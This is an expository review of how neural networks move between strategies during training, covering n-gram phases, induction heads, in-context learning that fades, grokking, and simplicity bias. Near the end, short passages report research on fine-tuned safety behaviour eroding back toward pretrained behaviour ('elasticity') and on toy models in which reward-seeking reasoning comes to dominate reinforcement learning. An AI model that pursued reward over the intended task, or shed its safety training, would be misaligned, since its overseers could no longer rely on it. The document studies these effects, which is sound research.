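Edelman and colleagues also trained models on sequences in which each token depends on the previous two. A model with three heads per layer went through four phases (uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram), while models with a single head per layer never reached the trigram phase.

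These measurements of the outputs and the attention do not fully explain what happened to the unigram strategy. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the parts responsible for the strategies in a similar network that also had feed-forward layers. They replaced the signal on one connection at a time with an average value and measured how much the prediction changed. In the unigram phase, the first attention layer averaged over the whole sequence, and the feed-forward layer after it turned the average into a prediction. The current token played almost no part. When the bigram phase began, the first attention layer stopped averaging and focused on the previous token.

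The first layer was therefore reused for a different computation, which is one of the four meanings of "abandoned". This differs from the linear network, where the strong component stays in place while the weak one grows. Gibson and colleagues traced the parts that each phase depended on, but they did not search the later network for a latent copy of the unigram strategy.

### How the two layers align

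The second drop in the loss comes late because neither layer is much use until the other is nearly right. Edelman and colleagues showed this with a simplified model that has two sets of weights. The first-layer weights determine how far back the model looks from each earlier position, and the second-layer weights form a table for comparing the token found there with the current token. Each position then adds to the score of the token it holds.

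If the model looks back zero steps and the table gives every pair of tokens the same value, every position counts equally, which is the unigram strategy. If the model looks back one step and the table gives a positive value only to identical tokens, a position counts only when the token before it matches the current one. This is the bigram strategy, without the add-one correction.

Edelman and colleagues calculated the first two steps of gradient descent for chains with two tokens, starting with all weights equal. In the first step, the table's entries for identical tokens grow about four times as much as the others, so the second layer moves towards the bigram solution. The first layer's gradient is largest for looking back zero steps and gets smaller with distance, which favours the unigram solution instead. By the second step, the table favours identical tokens, so the first layer's gradient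 is largest for looking back one step.

The first layer thus gets a useful signal only after the second layer has moved towards its final form. The two sets of weights also multiply each other, as in the two-layer linear network, which helps explain why the change starts slowly and then becomes rapid.

The calculation also predicted that, on the way to the bigram solution, the first layer would put extra weight on looking back three or five steps as well as one, although only one step is useful in the end. This is because some two-token chains tend to alternate and others tend to repeat. Tokens an odd number of steps apart usually differ in alternating chains and match in repeating ones, so they carry information about the chain, while tokens two steps apart usually match in both. Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop, which is good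 evidence that the simplified model captures part of the real process.

The simplified model spent much less time in the unigram phase than the transformer did, and sometimes skipped that phase, even though it can represent the unigram strategy. The evidence that the second layer learns first was less clear in the transformers than in the simplified model. The proof that two steps are enough to reach the bigram solution requires changing the training data between them.

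### Whether the unigram solution causes the delay

To test whether the unigram phase helps the network reach the bigram solution or holds it back, Edelman and colleagues changed the data so that unigram counts were nearly useless. In a two-token chain where A and B have the same probability of repeating, each makes up half of a long sequence, so counting tokens predicts no better than guessing. Networks trained on chains close to this kind learned much faster, without the long plateau, even when tested on the original chains.

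This suggests that a simple solution can delay a better one, the opposite of what happens with staircase functions. In the unigram solution, the first layer attends to the wrong positions, and the network must unlearn this before it can count pairs.

The experiment does not fully isolate this effect, because the new chains also have a stronger bigram signal, which might be enough to explain the faster learning. The average squared correlation between neighbouring tokens is 1/6 in the original two-token chains and about 1/3 in the symmetric ones. The simplified model provides some separate support for the original interpretation, since on exactly symmetric chains its first gradient step no longer pushes the first layer towards the unigram solution. Edelman and colleagues say only that the unigram solution may delay the bigram one.

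### Why training stalls at shorter contexts

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) proves that the gradient almost vanishes at the shorter-context solutions, for any context length and any number of tokens.

For example, suppose that B follows "A A" with probability 0.8 and "B A" with probability 0.2, and that the two contexts are equally common. The bigram strategy uses only the final A, so it gives B a probability of 0.5 in both contexts. This is too low by 0.3 in the first context and too high by 0.3 in the second. If a small change to a parameter affects both predictions equally, its benefit in one context cancels its harm in the other, and the gradient is zero. The network can improve only through a change that affects the two predictions differently.

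Varre and colleagues built a two-layer transformer in which no single parameter can make that change. One first-layer head copies the token one step back, another the token two steps back, and so on. The second layer finds earlier positions where all the copied tokens match the current context and averages the tokens found there. To turn a trigram model into a bigram one, they switched off the head that looks two steps back and set the second layer's weights on its output to zero. Adjusting either the head or those weights alone then has no effect, because the head's output is multiplied by the weights and both are zero. The linear network stalls near zero for the same reason.

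The gradient vanishes completely only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights, so these solutions are "near-stationary". Still, a trigram experiment with a five-token vocabulary and sequences of only 32 tokens had clear plateaus. Both first-layer heads initially spread their attention evenly. At the bigram plateau, both attended to the previous token, and then one switched to the token two steps back. The network had therefore been using two heads to do what one could, much like the duplicate neurons in saddle-to-saddle theory.

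The proof explains why training would slow down near these solutions, but not why it reaches them or in what order. Under certain assumptions, a strategy that matches only the token two steps back, ignoring the previous token, is also near-stationary. The two tokens are equally informative on average in these random trigram chains, so the bigram solution isn't special.

The order of learning may depend on how much each part of the context matters. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, used a single fixed process in which three groups of earlier positions influenced the next token to different degrees. All the heads first attended to the most influential group. One head then moved to the second group while the others compensated, and later another moved to the third. When all three groups were equally influential,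 the network learned one of them first and the other two together. The first pattern stayed in use throughout because the final prediction still depended on it.

It is also unclear how networks leave a plateau. Varre and colleagues suggest that either the curvature of the loss or random noise in the gradients could push them out. In the experiments in *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), however, gradient noise helped keep transformers at a simple solution that ignored part of the input. Most of those results come from a single random seed, and where several seeds were used, the plateau's length varied considerably between them.

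### Global word pairs and in-context copying

In Edelman and colleagues' task, unigram counts are a poor strategy once the network can count pairs. In language models, early strategies such as predicting "Obama" after "Barack" often remain useful. *Birth of a Transformer* describes a task where this is also true. Most characters follow fixed bigram probabilities estimated from Shakespeare, but a few "trigger" characters are followed by a character that varies between sequences. In one sequence, for example, "a" might always be followed by "b", and "t" by "s". The network must memorise the fixed probabilities, but after a trigger it has to copy the character that followed that trigger earlier in the sequence.

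A two-layer transformer predicted the character after a repeated trigger with over 99 per cent accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95 per cent when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55 per cent. To see how the mechanism formed, the researchers used a simpler model with many of its weights frozen at random values. It learned the global bigrams first. Learning these requires only one feed-forward matrix that links each character to its likely successors, so it doesn't depend on any other layer being trained first.

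Copying took longer because its parts had to form in order, starting nearest the output. The output matrix, which turns an attended character into a prediction, learned first. It can begin learning while attention is still spread evenly, because the correct character after a repeated trigger is always somewhere in the context, while other characters are there only by chance. Its progress let the second layer's attention learn to focus on the right positions, which in turn let the first layer learn to attend to the previous character. When the researchers froze the output matrix, training the attention weights achieved nothing.

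The network still used the global bigrams after the copying mechanism formed. It added the feed-forward and attention outputs, and when the two favored different tokens, it often predicted the copied one. The matrix that stored the bigrams drifted slightly from the true table late in training, possibly because it had also begun to use signals from the induction head. An early strategy can therefore survive in roughly its original place while its parameters gain another function.

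The early strategy also affected copying, which worked better on new data when the bigram table could not help predict the characters after triggers. In one version of the training data, those characters came from the global bigram probabilities, so the table already predicted them fairly well. Networks trained on this version copied unusual characters less accurately than networks trained with random characters after triggers.

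### Repeated outputs and hidden progress

A network can change internally while its loss stays flat. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) examines these changes in several simple tasks. In the main task, a one-layer transformer receives 16 numbers and must output the first, then the sum of each neighbouring pair. Sums wrap around at 17, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12.

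During the plateau, the network had learned a partial solution, in which it repeated the first number correctly but got most of the sums wrong. In other tasks, networks also learned an easier part of the answer first. When adding numbers of up to four digits, for example, they first learned whether the total had an extra leading digit.

The wrong answers were also repetitive. Within about 50 training steps, roughly 80 per cent of output tokens matched the token after them. The network's hidden states, the vectors from which it computes its predictions, came to point in nearly the same direction at different positions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction). Neither pattern was present at the start, so training produced both.

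Repetition in the training data could not fully explain this. In a task where neighbouring correct outputs were never equal, networks still used only a few different tokens during the plateau, and the similarity between hidden states reached 0.8. But repetitive sequences seem to be easy to learn. When the correct output was the first number repeated, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Trained language models also repeat themselves when they are uncertain, but separate evidence would be needed to show that the cause is the same.

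While the loss was almost flat, the network's attention to the correct numbers gradually increased. Gopalani and Hu tested whether this affected learning by scaling the attention. Multiplying it by 10 at the correct positions from the start made the network learn faster, and the similarity between hidden states peaked at only about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau and the repetition.

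In another test, they gave a new network the final attention weights and embeddings from a completed run and trained only the remaining parts. The plateau disappeared. Giving it the final feed-forward weights instead made little difference. Slow learning of attention therefore causes much of the delay on this task, but why attention learns slowly is still unknown.

Gopalani and Hu looked for the same signs in two families of language models with public checkpoints. They had Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 science questions. The average similarity between hidden states was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many outputs were a single token repeated, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to about 0.43 by step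 600.

These checks show that large models behave the same way, but not that the cause is the same. A model that has learned only the optimal constant solution would also give the same most likely token every time, regardless of its attention. Gopalani and Hu didn't change the attention in Pythia or OLMo-2, so their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Lower-order counts in the finished network

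Despite the name "bigram phase", a finished induction head may still include unigram counts in its calculation, according to *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026). Because attention weights are finite in practice, the second layer gives some attention to positions that don't match, whereas earlier theories assumed that it attends only to exact matches.

In the sequence A B A B A A B A, seven tokens have another token before them. Four follow an A (B, B, A and B), and three follow a B (all of them A). Suppose the second layer gives each position after an A six times as much attention as each position after a B. The probability of B is then

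(3 × 6)/(4 × 6 + 3 × 1) = 18/27 = 0.67,

exactly what the bigram rule gives with its add-one correction. The same number is also a weighted average of two simpler estimates. The plain bigram frequency, 3/4, has a weight of 20/27, and the plain unigram frequency, 3/7, has a weight of 7/27. About a quarter of this "bigram" prediction therefore comes from unigram counts.

In general, if matching positions get e^β times as much attention as the others, a large β leaves only the bigram frequency, and β = 0 leaves only the unigram frequency. This resembles classical interpolation, but the mixture also adjusts to each sequence. If the current token has never appeared before, no position matches, so the network backs off entirely to unigram counts without a separate rule.

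With longer contexts, the head can also use partial matches. D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on sequences where each token depended on the previous two, and found that the networks used partial matches when they helped. In one set of chains, the probabilities after "A B" were unrelated to those after "C B", so a partial match carried no information about the full context. If these sequences began with a special start token, the trained networks attended only to exact matches and the start token, which adds the same small amount to every possible prediction, much like the "+1" in the bigram rule. Without the start token, the networks spread their attention over partial matches as a substitute for it.

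In a second set of chains, contexts that ended in the same token had similar next-token probabilities, so what followed "C B" helped predict what would follow "A B". Here the networks used partial matches even with a start token. They also gave more weight to matches on the most recent token, which was the more informative one. A hand-built network with only two adjustable numbers, one for each earlier token, performed as well as the fully trained transformers.

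The networks dropped lower-order counts when something else worked better, so these counts seem to stay in the final calculation because they improve it. This is a fallback, but it is unknown whether it is also resurfacing. In an attention-only network, raising β from zero would turn a unigram head into a bigram head, so the same parameters could produce both the early strategy and the later fallback. But in Gibson and colleagues' network, the early unigram counts came from the first attention layer, which later did something else. D'Angelo and colleagues studied finished networks rather than following the parameters from the unigram phase, so their results do not show which of these possibilities is correct.

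### What these tasks leave out

The best possible strategy for a Markov chain is an n-gram strategy. Once a network has found it, there is nothing more to learn, so these tasks can't show what happens to n-gram predictions after a network learns grammar, facts or the topic of a text. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) instead uses sequences from an artificial grammar with nested rules. The transformers first relied on statistics of pairs and triples of tokens, then learned the rules in stages. Some triples looked like the product of one rule but were actually the end of one rule's product and the start of another's. The networks couldn't tell the difference from nearby tokens alone, so their early errors matched those of a trigram strategy.

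Vocabulary size also matters. With two tokens, a sequence of 100 contains dozens of examples of every pair, but with 50,000, most possible pairs never occur in a given text, so in-context counts would be too sparse for most predictions. A language model therefore needs statistics from its whole training set, while Edelman and colleagues' networks do not. In their unigram phase, these networks count tokens in the current sequence, which is a different strategy from the corpus-wide unigram predictions a language model makes early in training. The Shakespeare task is more realistic because it includes both kinds of knowledge, but its rule for when to copy is still artificial.

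Small tasks also produce unusually clear plateaus in the loss because the model has only one skill to learn at a time. Natural text contains many patterns that differ in frequency and difficulty. A language model could learn each one abruptly and still have a smooth overall loss if the sudden improvements happened at different times. To detect n-gram phases in such a model, researchers have to compare its predictions directly with n-gram counts from its training data.

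## Strategies that lose their lead or return as training continues

A network that has learned to count pairs in random Markov chains keeps doing so because no other strategy predicts better. On other tasks, a network can either work out the answer from its input or remember it from training, and the dominant strategy can change more than once. In-context learning, in which a network solves a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters, sometimes becomes dominant and then fades as training continues. Researchers call this transience. Unlike remembered answers, in-context learning also works on unfamiliar examples, so as it fades, a network can get worse at handling new cases while its training loss improves.

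### A labelling task with two routes to the answer

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to label handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two labelled drawings followed by a third, the query, whose label the network had to predict. One of the labelled drawings always showed the same character as the query, and each character kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore either copy the label of the matching drawing or memorise the labels of all 12,800 characters. Each character had 20 drawings, so copying usually meant recognising the same character in two different drawings.

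Both routes give the same answer on the training sequences. Singh and colleagues used four evaluation sets to separate them. Suppose that character K has label 7 in training, M has label 12 and P has label 30, and that the query is K:

| Evaluation set | Labelled drawings | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | K = 0, M = 1 | Only copying gives 0 |
| In-weights | M = 12, P = 30 | Only memory can give 7 |
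| Hybrid | M = 7, P = 30 | Memory can give 7, or pick it out from the two labels present |
| Flipped | K = 12, M = 7 | Copying gives 12 and memory gives 7 |

For every set except the in-weights one, they compared only the network's scores for the two labels present, so guessing would be right half the time.

In-context learning emerged first and dominated the output. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network showed signs of both in-context learning and memory, and gradually shifted toward memory. By the end, it chose the remembered label on almost all the flipped sequences and had lost the ability to use new labels.

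The network had learned which label belonged to which character, but it could use this knowledge only to choose between labels in its input. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid strategy "context-constrained in-weights learning". The network scored 98.7 per cent on the hybrid set, but on the in-weights set it found the correct label only 0.08 per cent of the time, even in a run 16 times as long. Guessing among 12,800 labels would be right about 0.008 per cent of the time.

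Whether this counts as a move from simple to complex depends on what "simple" means. The hybrid strategy takes much longer to describe than the copying rule because it has to store thousands of pairings. But a transformer with a single attention layer learned the hybrid strategy just as well, while in-context copying needs two layers.

### Swapping layers between checkpoints

Singh and colleagues combined layers from different checkpoints to find out which part of the network had changed. They first gave every checkpoint the second layer and output weights from the end of training. This made little difference to checkpoints from after the initial plateau. Those that copied labels in context continued to do so, even though their new second layer came from a network that no longer did.

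They then fixed the first layer and input weights at one checkpoint and took the rest of the network from later checkpoints. The behaviour stopped changing at the checkpoint where the first layer was fixed, so changes in that layer explain the switch between strategies.

The attention patterns suggest how this works. While in-context learning dominated, first-layer heads at each label's position attended to the drawing before it, as in an ordinary induction head. Later, these heads attended to the label itself. Singh and colleagues think the heads learned to turn each label into a typical representation of its character, which the second layer could match to the query as it had matched the drawing. The researchers could not check this directly.

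The network had thus only partly abandoned in-context learning. The strategy no longer controlled the output, and its first-layer heads now did something different. But its second-layer heads still did almost the same job, and restoring an earlier first layer was enough to bring the strategy back.

### How the strategies help and hinder each other

The shared second layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. Singh and colleagues trained new networks on sequences in which the labels kept changing, so that only in-context learning could work. These networks stalled on a long plateau. When they gave one network the finished second layer from the original run and kept it fixed, that network learned quickly. In-context learning was therefore easier to acquire when another strategy was also available.

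The finished second layer might have helped only because it had once taken part in in-context learning. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues trained another network only on hybrid sequences, where copying from a matching drawing was impossible. Second layers saved after roughly 10 million to 32 million training sequences still enabled new networks to learn in context. Earlier ones did not, presumably because they were too undeveloped, and neither did later ones, which had probably become too specialised.

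The strategies also compete, because each requires different attention patterns in the first layer. When Singh and colleagues switched the hybrid-only network to the original training data at an early checkpoint, in-context learning appeared briefly and then faded. It never appeared when they made the switch later. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition".

In-context learning is not necessary for the hybrid to develop. When Singh and colleagues prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, in-context learning disappeared, but the hybrid developed almost as usual. In-context learning also did not depend on a lucky set of starting weights. When they retrained the network with the three first-layer heads that had supported in-context learning switched off from the start, it still emerged after a short delay.

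A small mathematical model reproduces the rise and fall. In simplified form, its loss is

(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + competition penalty,

where E₁ is the error of in-context learning, E₂ is the error of the hybrid, and μ is a small disadvantage of in-context learning. Each strategy has three parts, and they share two of them. The penalty discourages the network from keeping both unshared parts. The hybrid's unshared part is larger, so it takes longer to learn.

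When in-context learning is perfect, E₁ = 0. If μ = 0.1, the first term is still 0.1 × E₂, so gradient descent continues to improve the hybrid, and the penalty eventually removes the unshared part of in-context learning. If μ = 0, the first term is zero, so nothing pushes the network towards the hybrid, and in-context learning, the faster strategy, stays.

This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. Its disadvantage in the real task may come from having to match different drawings of the same character, while the hybrid strategy matches a drawing to a fixed label. Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching drawing in each training sequence identical to the query. The hybrid strategy was still possible, but in-context learning now emerged and persisted. It also showed no sign of declining in 12-layer transformers. However, it fades so slowly in networks of that size that it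 had not disappeared completely even in the comparison run.

Whether in-context learning emerges and lasts also depends on other details of the data and architecture. It never emerged with 1,600 characters and five drawings of each. With 12,800 characters and the same number of drawings of each, a network that also had feed-forward layers lost in-context learning and later regained it, although the training data had not changed. Singh and colleagues did not trace the parameters behind this recovery.

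### Competition among four algorithms

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) reports longer series of changes in transformers trained on Markov chains. Edelman and colleagues had used a new transition matrix for every sequence, but Park and colleagues used a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 matrices, so a network could benefit from memorising them.

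One approach, retrieval, averages the predictions of the memorised chains, weighting each chain by how well it explains the sequence so far. The other, inference, uses only counts from the current sequence. Each can use unigram or bigram statistics, which gives four algorithms.

For example, suppose a network has memorised two chains that differ only in how often B follows A, with a probability of 0.9 in the first chain and 0.2 in the second. If B follows each of the first three As in a sequence, those transitions are about 91 times as likely under the first chain as under the second. Bigram retrieval then gives B a probability of 0.89 after the next A, while bigram inference gives 0.8 if there are two possible tokens. Retrieval is closer to the first chain's probability of 0.9.

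Now suppose the sequence comes from a new chain, in which B follows A half the time. After 20 As, 10 of them followed by B, inference correctly gives 0.5. Retrieval gives 0.2, because the second chain is the better match of the two it can retrieve. A longer sequence would only increase that chain's weight.

Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the algorithms apart. The first shuffles a sequence, which affects predictions based on pairs but not those based on single tokens. The second gives the network a sequence from a new chain. If the network is using retrieval, its predictions are closer to the training matrices than to an equally large set of random matrices.

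Networks trained on few chains settled on retrieval, and those trained on many used inference. Networks trained on an intermediate number began with retrieval, moved to inference and slowly returned to retrieval. In one run with 128 chains, the error on both familiar and new chains fell sharply after about 600 steps, when an induction head formed. The error on new chains then began to rise, while the error on familiar ones did not.

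A weighted sum of the four algorithms reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly. When its weights were fitted only on familiar chains, the sum also predicted how the error on new chains would change. These results are strong evidence about the networks' behaviour, but they do not show that a network contains four separate mechanisms.

The order of the algorithms also depended on the network's design and the task. In another run with 128 chains and a different way of encoding positions, unigram retrieval stayed in the lead much longer. Making the network four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for bigram inference 16-fold, to 1,024, probably because larger networks memorise matrices more easily. With only two possible tokens instead of ten, bigram inference did not win even with 2,048 chains.

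### A trade-off between loss and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains many of these transitions as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is. In one of the paper's three tasks, each sequence is a series of coloured balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns. A memorising strategy stores the contents of every urn and works out which one the balls probably came from. A generalising strategy counts the colours seen so far, with a small correction like the "+1" in the bigram rule.

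With an intermediate number of urns, transformers were closer to the generalising strategy early in training and to the memorising one later. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the balance by treating training as a gradual accumulation of evidence. The log-odds in favour of memorising are

γN^(1−α)ΔL − C,

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the average loss, and C is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence accumulates. At zero, the two strategies have equal weight in the output. Early in training, N is small, so the complexity penalty favours counting. Later, the lower loss of the memorising strategy outweighs its penalty.

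The strategies have equal weight when N = (C/γΔL)^(1/(1−α)). If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the penalty would quadruple the time to this point. More urns increase the penalty, since there is more to store. They can also make the two strategies' predictions more alike, which reduces the advantage of memorising. The transition could then take so long that it never happens in practice.

Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing the code and data it requires. They then fitted three constants to the outputs of 11 training runs in each set-up. The fit was very close across 72 set-ups, with an average R² of 0.97 for a linear regression task. In wider networks, the fitted penalty for complexity was smaller and memorisation was more common, which agrees with Park and colleagues' findings.

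These networks still move from simple to complex strategies, as measured by description length. Surprisingly, the simpler strategy generalises better, so further training makes the network worse on new tasks.

The formula compares two strategies, and the evidence for memorising only grows, so the lead can change at most once. The formula therefore can't produce the switch from retrieval to inference and back. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that adding unigram and bigram versions of each strategy would solve this. But unigram retrieval can come before bigram inference even though it has to store the training chains, so compressed length alone would probably give the wrong order. How hard an induction head is to build may also matter. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that compressed length is only a rough guide to how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement.

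The formula also treats the strategies as separate, so it doesn't account for parts they share. In the character task, those shared parts largely explain why in-context learning emerges so quickly.

### Grokking and ungrokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples first and finds the general rule later. The standard example is addition that wraps around at 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. A network trained on some of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers soon gets all its training pairs right but does badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the rest rises to 100 per cent only after much more training.

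Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises large parameters. Even after a network gets every training example right, it can reduce its loss by giving the correct answers higher scores, but this usually requires larger parameters, which increase the penalty. They call a circuit (a mechanism inside the network) more efficient if it produces the same scores with smaller parameters.

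Memorisation comes first only because the network can learn it faster than the general rule. A memorising circuit has to store every training example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while the general rule's efficiency stays the same. Above some critical dataset size, the rule is more efficient, and gradient descent gradually strengthens it at the expense of memorisation.

Varma and colleagues tested whether these conditions are enough by building a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one for each solution, whose strengths could change during training. Grokking occurred when the general solution was more efficient but slower to learn. If it was less efficient, it never took over. If both solutions were learned equally fast, accuracy on new examples improved immediately.

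Experiments on real transformers also measured efficiency. Networks trained on random labels can only memorise, and as the dataset grew, they needed larger parameters to reach the same scores. Networks that had learned the general rule did not need larger parameters, although efficiency varied considerably between random seeds.

Grokking moves from a solution with a longer description to one with a shorter description, the opposite of the urn task. This is partly because memorising the urns gives a lower training loss than counting, while in modular addition both solutions can fit the training data. The description length of the parameters then determines which solution is preferred. But a preference for short descriptions can't explain why the network memorises first, which depends on how fast gradient descent can build each solution.

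The theory also predicts that grokking can reverse, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained a network on the full dataset until it had perfect test accuracy, then continued training on a subset. The network already answered every example in the subset correctly, and none of them contradicted the general rule. Test accuracy still fell almost to zero when the subset was small enough, but it stayed high for larger subsets, with a sharp transition between the two outcomes.

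The strength of the weight decay hardly affected this threshold. The theory also predicted this, because changing the weight decay affects both circuits without changing their relative efficiency. Similar experiments on many other tasks produced ungrokking too.

Near the critical dataset size, a network can end up between the two solutions. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly settled at intermediate test accuracy, including one that reached 83 per cent.

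Weight decay's tendency to favour efficient circuits doesn't fully explain grokking, which can also happen without weight decay, though usually more slowly. Gradient descent itself may have a similar tendency. The idea is also harder to apply to language models, which combine many circuits that each handle part of the task.

### Stored or relearned

Ungrokking brings back memorisation, but perhaps not the original memorising circuit. The theory allows for either possibility. In Varma and colleagues' simulation, the less efficient solution either kept a small strength or dropped to zero, depending on how the output scaled with the size of the parameters. In their ungrokking experiment, they measured test accuracy and did not track an early memorising circuit through training.

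A network's mistakes could help to show whether it kept an earlier memorising circuit or formed a new one. A memorising circuit gives fairly arbitrary answers to sums it has not seen. Researchers could train a network on a small subset of sums until it memorised them, add the other examples until it learned the rule, and then return to the original subset. If its new mistakes matched its old ones more closely than the mistakes of other networks trained on the same subset did, some of the original solution probably survived. Faster memorisation the second time would be weaker evidence, since the network might just have better representations of the numbers.

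Park and colleagues have more direct evidence for relearning. They could reconstruct the training matrices from feed-forward neurons after the network returned to bigram retrieval, but not while it was using bigram inference. This suggests that the network stored the matrices again, or at least in a new form. They call this evidence preliminary, and their method might have missed matrices stored in another way.

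In the character task, by contrast, the network clearly kept using a large part of the old mechanism. A network could therefore recover a strategy by relearning one missing part, without fully returning to its old parameters or learning from scratch. Researchers would have to examine each layer to recognise this kind of recovery.

### The pull of pretraining in language models

Developers usually train a language model in at least two stages. They pretrain it on an enormous collection of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller dataset to make it follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training tends to push a fine-tuned model back towards its pretrained behaviour. They call this elasticity.

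One theory treats a language model as a data compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. The theory predicts that when the model is trained further on a small new dataset, its compression of each earlier dataset gets worse at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large as the fine-tuning dataset, the effect on fine-tuned behaviour should be on the order of 10,000 times as large as the effect on pretrained behaviour.

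The theorem assumes a particular data distribution and a model trained on all the datasets together. In practice, developers train on the datasets one after another, often without revisiting the earlier data. The theorem is therefore suggestive but does not prove that real fine-tuning behaves this way.

Ji and colleagues first tested whether a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones (backward). They used three models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters and three datasets. Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, but the difference ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. The two directions also used different texts, so the gap might partly reflect how predictable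 each set of outputs was.

In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of desirable output, such as safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more desirable examples started the second stage with better scores, but their scores declined faster and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the models getting close to their pretrained behaviour. Larger models, and models with more pretraining, also declined faster at first.

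A fall in a model's safety score after training on unsafe answers is weak evidence that an old strategy from pretraining returned, because that training directly teaches the model to give unsafe answers. A stronger test would be to train the model further on data unrelated to safety and check whether its outputs moved towards those of the original pretrained model. Ji and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety behaviour, which fits their account better. Even then, researchers would need to trace the parameters to know whether the pretrained behaviour had remained in place.

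*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to individual training examples. It proposes that examples pull the model back toward its earlier behavior most strongly when their target outputs differ greatly from the fine-tuned model's predictions. If so, the choice of examples would matter more than the amount of further training.

### Which strategies spread in reinforcement learning

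Reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding successful actions or outputs, can also produce a series of strategies. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent learning to reach cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then took a more definite route towards the corner, passing through the cheese if possible. Finally, it went directly to the cheese. Each strategy was more complex and performed better than the last.

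Reinforcement learning may also change how often a language model uses strategies it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that this training can lead a model to choose among strategies from its pretraining data depending on the problem. A strategy that rarely determined the output could therefore become dominant on some problems without the model having to learn it from scratch.

Training can also spread traits that the reward function does not score, if those traits are correlated with reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a simple simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each.

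Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, and reports that the framework held up in tests on different reinforcement learning set-ups. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one possible pressure, the variety of the training tasks. The model compares reasoning about what will be rewarded with behaviour that earns high reward without that reasoning. In this model, reward-seeking reasoning can become dominant if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

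## Test data that keep only simple statistics

In the small tasks above, experimenters could calculate each strategy's predictions exactly. This is much harder with photographs, because a network can combine average colours and pairwise correlations in many ways. Researchers can instead control which statistics the data contain. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained networks on simplified copies of a dataset and tested them on the real images. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, did the reverse, training on real data and testing the checkpoints on simplified data.

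Earlier work compared networks with simple classifiers instead of testing them on simplified data. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found that a linear classifier could account for most of a network's early performance, and that the network kept this part of its performance even after fitting every training example.

### Training on simplified copies

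Refinetti and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. They trained a convolutional network, ResNet18, on the real photographs and on three kinds of artificial image, always from the same starting weights. They then compared how well each version classified real photographs:

| Artificial training images | What they share with the real ones | Steps with the same accuracy |
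|---|---|---|
| Samples from one Gaussian distribution per class | Mean and covariance of each class | About 50 |
| Images from generative adversarial networks | The same, plus some higher-order structure | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | More accurate higher-order structure | About 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, the network learned as much about real frogs and trucks from Gaussian noise with the same means and covariances as the photographs as it did from the photographs themselves.

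The copies can't each add only one order of statistics. Cumulants measure what each order adds to the orders below it, and a distribution has either one nonzero cumulant, two, or infinitely many. A Gaussian has two, so any more accurate copy must have infinitely many. The experiment can therefore separate second-order statistics from everything above them, but it can't show that networks learn third-order statistics before fourth-order ones.

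The pattern also appeared in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. In the long run, the two-layer network did better on real photographs when trained on the Gaussian images than when trained on images from the adversarial networks. For such a simple network, accurate means and covariances seem to matter more than approximate higher-order structure.

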